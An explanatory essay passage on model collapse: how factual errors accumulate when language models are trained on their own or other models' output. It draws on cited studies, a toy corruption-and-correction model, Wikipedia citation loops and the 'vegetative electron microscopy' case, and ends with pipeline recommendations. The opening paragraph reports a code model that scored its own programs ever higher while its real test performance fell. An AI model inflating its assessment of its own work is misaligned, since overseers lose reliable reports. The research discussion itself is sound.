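The checker may also change with the model. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) finetuned code models over successive rounds, each time on 5,000 programs the models had written. In the clearest failure, a model judging its own programs gave them rising scores while its results on programming tests fell. Fixed checks, such as whether a program compiles, kept the code valid and sometimes slowed the decline, but every series of rounds still ended below its starting point.

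Filtering for plausible text can do more harm than not filtering. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) finetuned OPT-125m over ten generations and kept the half of each generation's output to which the model assigned the highest probability. The training text retained 5% of the original rare words, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. A plausible wrong year would pass such a filter more easily than an unusual true one.

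### When facts fail before fluency does

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) finetuned Gemma 3 1B over successive generations with 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic text. They tested it on 500 questions in five subjects, including geography and world religions. The model soon produced gibberish when the text was purely synthetic, but with a mixture it kept giving well-formed answers while its accuracy declined.

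One question was what the Spanish wanted in the Americas. With 25% synthetic text, the model initially gave the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 99.9%. By the sixth generation it answered "escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 93.6%, and in the twelfth the probability was 95.7%. With 50% synthetic text, the answer had changed by the fourth generation. Unlike gibberish, these wrong answers would give a user no sign of a problem.

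This example is weak evidence because it covers a single question and one small model. Generation 0 should be the same unmodified model in every run, yet it answered the question correctly in two runs and incorrectly in the third, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

Other research also suggests that overall scores can hide a decline. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that standard validation measures stayed stable at first while the models' predictions were already becoming less varied. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that synthetic data could strengthen a model's best skills and weaken its worst ones, so an average could hide the loss. However, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a single round of training on synthetic data need not worsen validation performance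 at large scale, although textbook-style synthetic text did produce some patterns typical of collapse.

Average loss is an especially poor way to detect a single false claim. Suppose the probability a model gives to the reservoir's correct year falls from 90% to 0.1%. The model's loss on that token rises from 0.1 to 6.9. If the year appears once in a test of a million tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.000007.

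Le's experiment with changing facts comes closer to tracking individual claims. He invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and moved some of them between generations. Each training set was 30% current statements and 70% text from the previous model. When 40% of the people moved each generation, models that restarted from the original OPT-125m named an outdated city for 8% of people, and models that continued from the previous generation's parameters did so for 21%. Models trained only on current statements did so for at most 3%.

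When nobody moved, continuing from the previous model gave 65% accuracy, compared with 19% for restarting. A developer who continues training an old model may therefore keep more of both its true facts and its old errors, even if the new training text is clean. The errors in this experiment were outdated facts, though, so it didn't test claims that a teacher invented.

### A toy model of false claims

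A simple calculation shows how false claims can build up. Suppose every generation rewrites the previous generation's text. In each round, a fraction *c* of the true claims becomes false, and a fraction *r* of the false claims becomes true. If *x* is the share of false claims, then

*x*(next) = (1 − *r*) *x* + *c* (1 − *x*).

Suppose 1% of true claims become false each time and 95% of false claims survive, so *c* is 0.01 and *r* is 0.05. These rates are illustrative, since no one has measured them for a real pipeline. The share stops changing when the number of newly false claims equals the number of corrected ones, which happens at

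*x* = *c* / (*c* + *r*) = 0.01/0.06 = 16.7%.

If the starting text is entirely true, the false share is 1% after one generation, 4.4% after five and 11.8% after 20. It never rises by more than one percentage point in a generation, so a developer who compares each model only with the one before it may not be alarmed.

Checking can change both rates.

| Check in each generation | True claims that become false | False claims that become true | Long-run false share |
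|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 16.7% |
| Comparison with the previous generation's text, reversing 80% of all changes | 0.2% | 1% | 16.7% |
| Outside evidence, correcting half of the remaining false claims | 0.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| The same, but also making 1% of true claims false | 1.5% | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| A judge that shares the false beliefs and reverses 80% of corrections | 1% | 1% | 50% |

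Checking each generation's text against the previous generation's reverses good changes as readily as bad ones. This slows the decline by a factor of about five but doesn't change its endpoint. Checking against outside evidence works much better because it can also correct errors from earlier generations. A judge that shares the models' false beliefs is worse than no judge, because it restores errors that a later model had corrected.

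The toy model treats all claims alike, but the long-run share of false claims depends heavily on how easily someone can correct them. Models and checkers will encounter the correct date of a famous bridge many times, while the correction rate for claims about an obscure reservoir may be close to zero. With a correction rate of 0.1% and the same 1% corruption rate, 91% of such claims would eventually be false. The overall error rate could therefore be low even if most claims about obscure subjects were false.

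### When the error leaves the pipeline

A model's output can return to training data even if no developer deliberately reuses it. A journalist might ask the student about the reservoir and print "1931" in an anniversary article. An encyclopedia editor could cite the article, and a later crawl could collect both pages as human-written text. An auditor who looked for outside evidence would then find two apparent sources for the teacher's year.

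People have created loops like this on Wikipedia without language models. In 2009, someone added the wrong release year, 1991, to the article on the Casio F-91W watch. The BBC repeated it in 2011. Primary sources confirmed that the correct year was 1989, but editors had trouble removing the error because the BBC is normally a reliable source. They restored the right year only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, described the mistake in 2019.

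Deleting such a claim doesn't always end the loop. In 2007, a Wikipedia editor wrote that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Someone removed the sentence in 2010, but it returned in 2015 with a source from 2011. Someone else invented a career break for the comedian Dave Gorman, and when others questioned it, an editor cited a newspaper article published after the claim appeared on Wikipedia. Gorman denied the story on television. All these false claims predate ChatGPT, and there is no sign that a language model was involved.

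Language models have a part in the history of "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase for a technique that doesn't exist. The phrase seems to have two origins, neither of them a model. Software that digitized papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in papers by Iranian scientists, probably because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. By 2025, more than 20 papers contained it.

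Researchers at Queensland University of Technology reported that year that GPT-3 completed passages from the old papers with the false phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Some later models still produced it. This is good evidence that models learned the error from their training text. Showing that a model put the phrase into a particular paper is much harder, because an author could have copied it or made the same translation mistake. The case therefore does not establish that models caused the phrase to spread through journals.

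None of these cases documents the whole loop, from a model's invention through publication to another model's training. Song and colleagues consider it likely for computer code, since programmers already publish large amounts of AI-written code that later models may train on. People can interrupt the loop by rejecting bad output. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that people and institutions select which machine-made contributions persist and so become future training data. But the BBC and the Wikipedia editors also chose what to publish, and they missed the wrong year for the watch.

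Le also modeled people choosing between asking a model and researching a fact themselves. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and doing the research subtracts 0.3. People will ask the model as long as its accuracy is above 70%. As more of them do, less new information reaches the next training set, and the model's accuracy falls until it settles at 70%, where asking is no better than research. If checking an answer subtracts only 0.05, and users do the research only when the answer is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. These figures come from theory and simulation, not observations of real users, but they suggest that links to original documents could improve later training data as well as the current answer.

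### What to keep fixed across generations

Developers need a reference set of human-written documents that no model has rewritten and no student trains on. Where possible, these documents should predate the widespread use of language models, as should the outside sources in an audit. Developers should ask every generation the same questions about the documents, including many about obscure subjects, and record which answers change as well as the average score. Questions and answers about facts that can change, such as where someone lives, need dates.

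A similar set can help screen text from the web. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) compares a corpus with older human text on three measures: variety of vocabulary, frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. In small experiments, the resulting score ranked corpora fairly well by their amount of synthetic text. The experiments did not include text that had passed through several generations of models, and the score doesn't show whether a date is correct. It is better suited to choosing which collections to investigate.

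The developer should keep each text's generation number with it throughout the pipeline, and label a web page of unknown origin "unknown" instead of 0. The most useful rule is to make every new rewrite from a generation 0 document. In the toy model, the false share would then stay at 1% instead of rising towards 17%, because each teacher would start from the original claims. The teacher could still add errors from its own memory, so the developer would need to check for added claims.

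The developer also needs fresh root sources. If each generation took 10% of its claims directly from accurate human-written documents and rewrote the rest from the previous generation's text, the long-run false share in the toy model would fall from 16.7% to 5.8%. At 30%, it would fall to 2.0%. But the new documents have to contain the facts in question. For example, a scan of the construction log would correct the 1931 date, but more copies of the reservoir page wouldn't.
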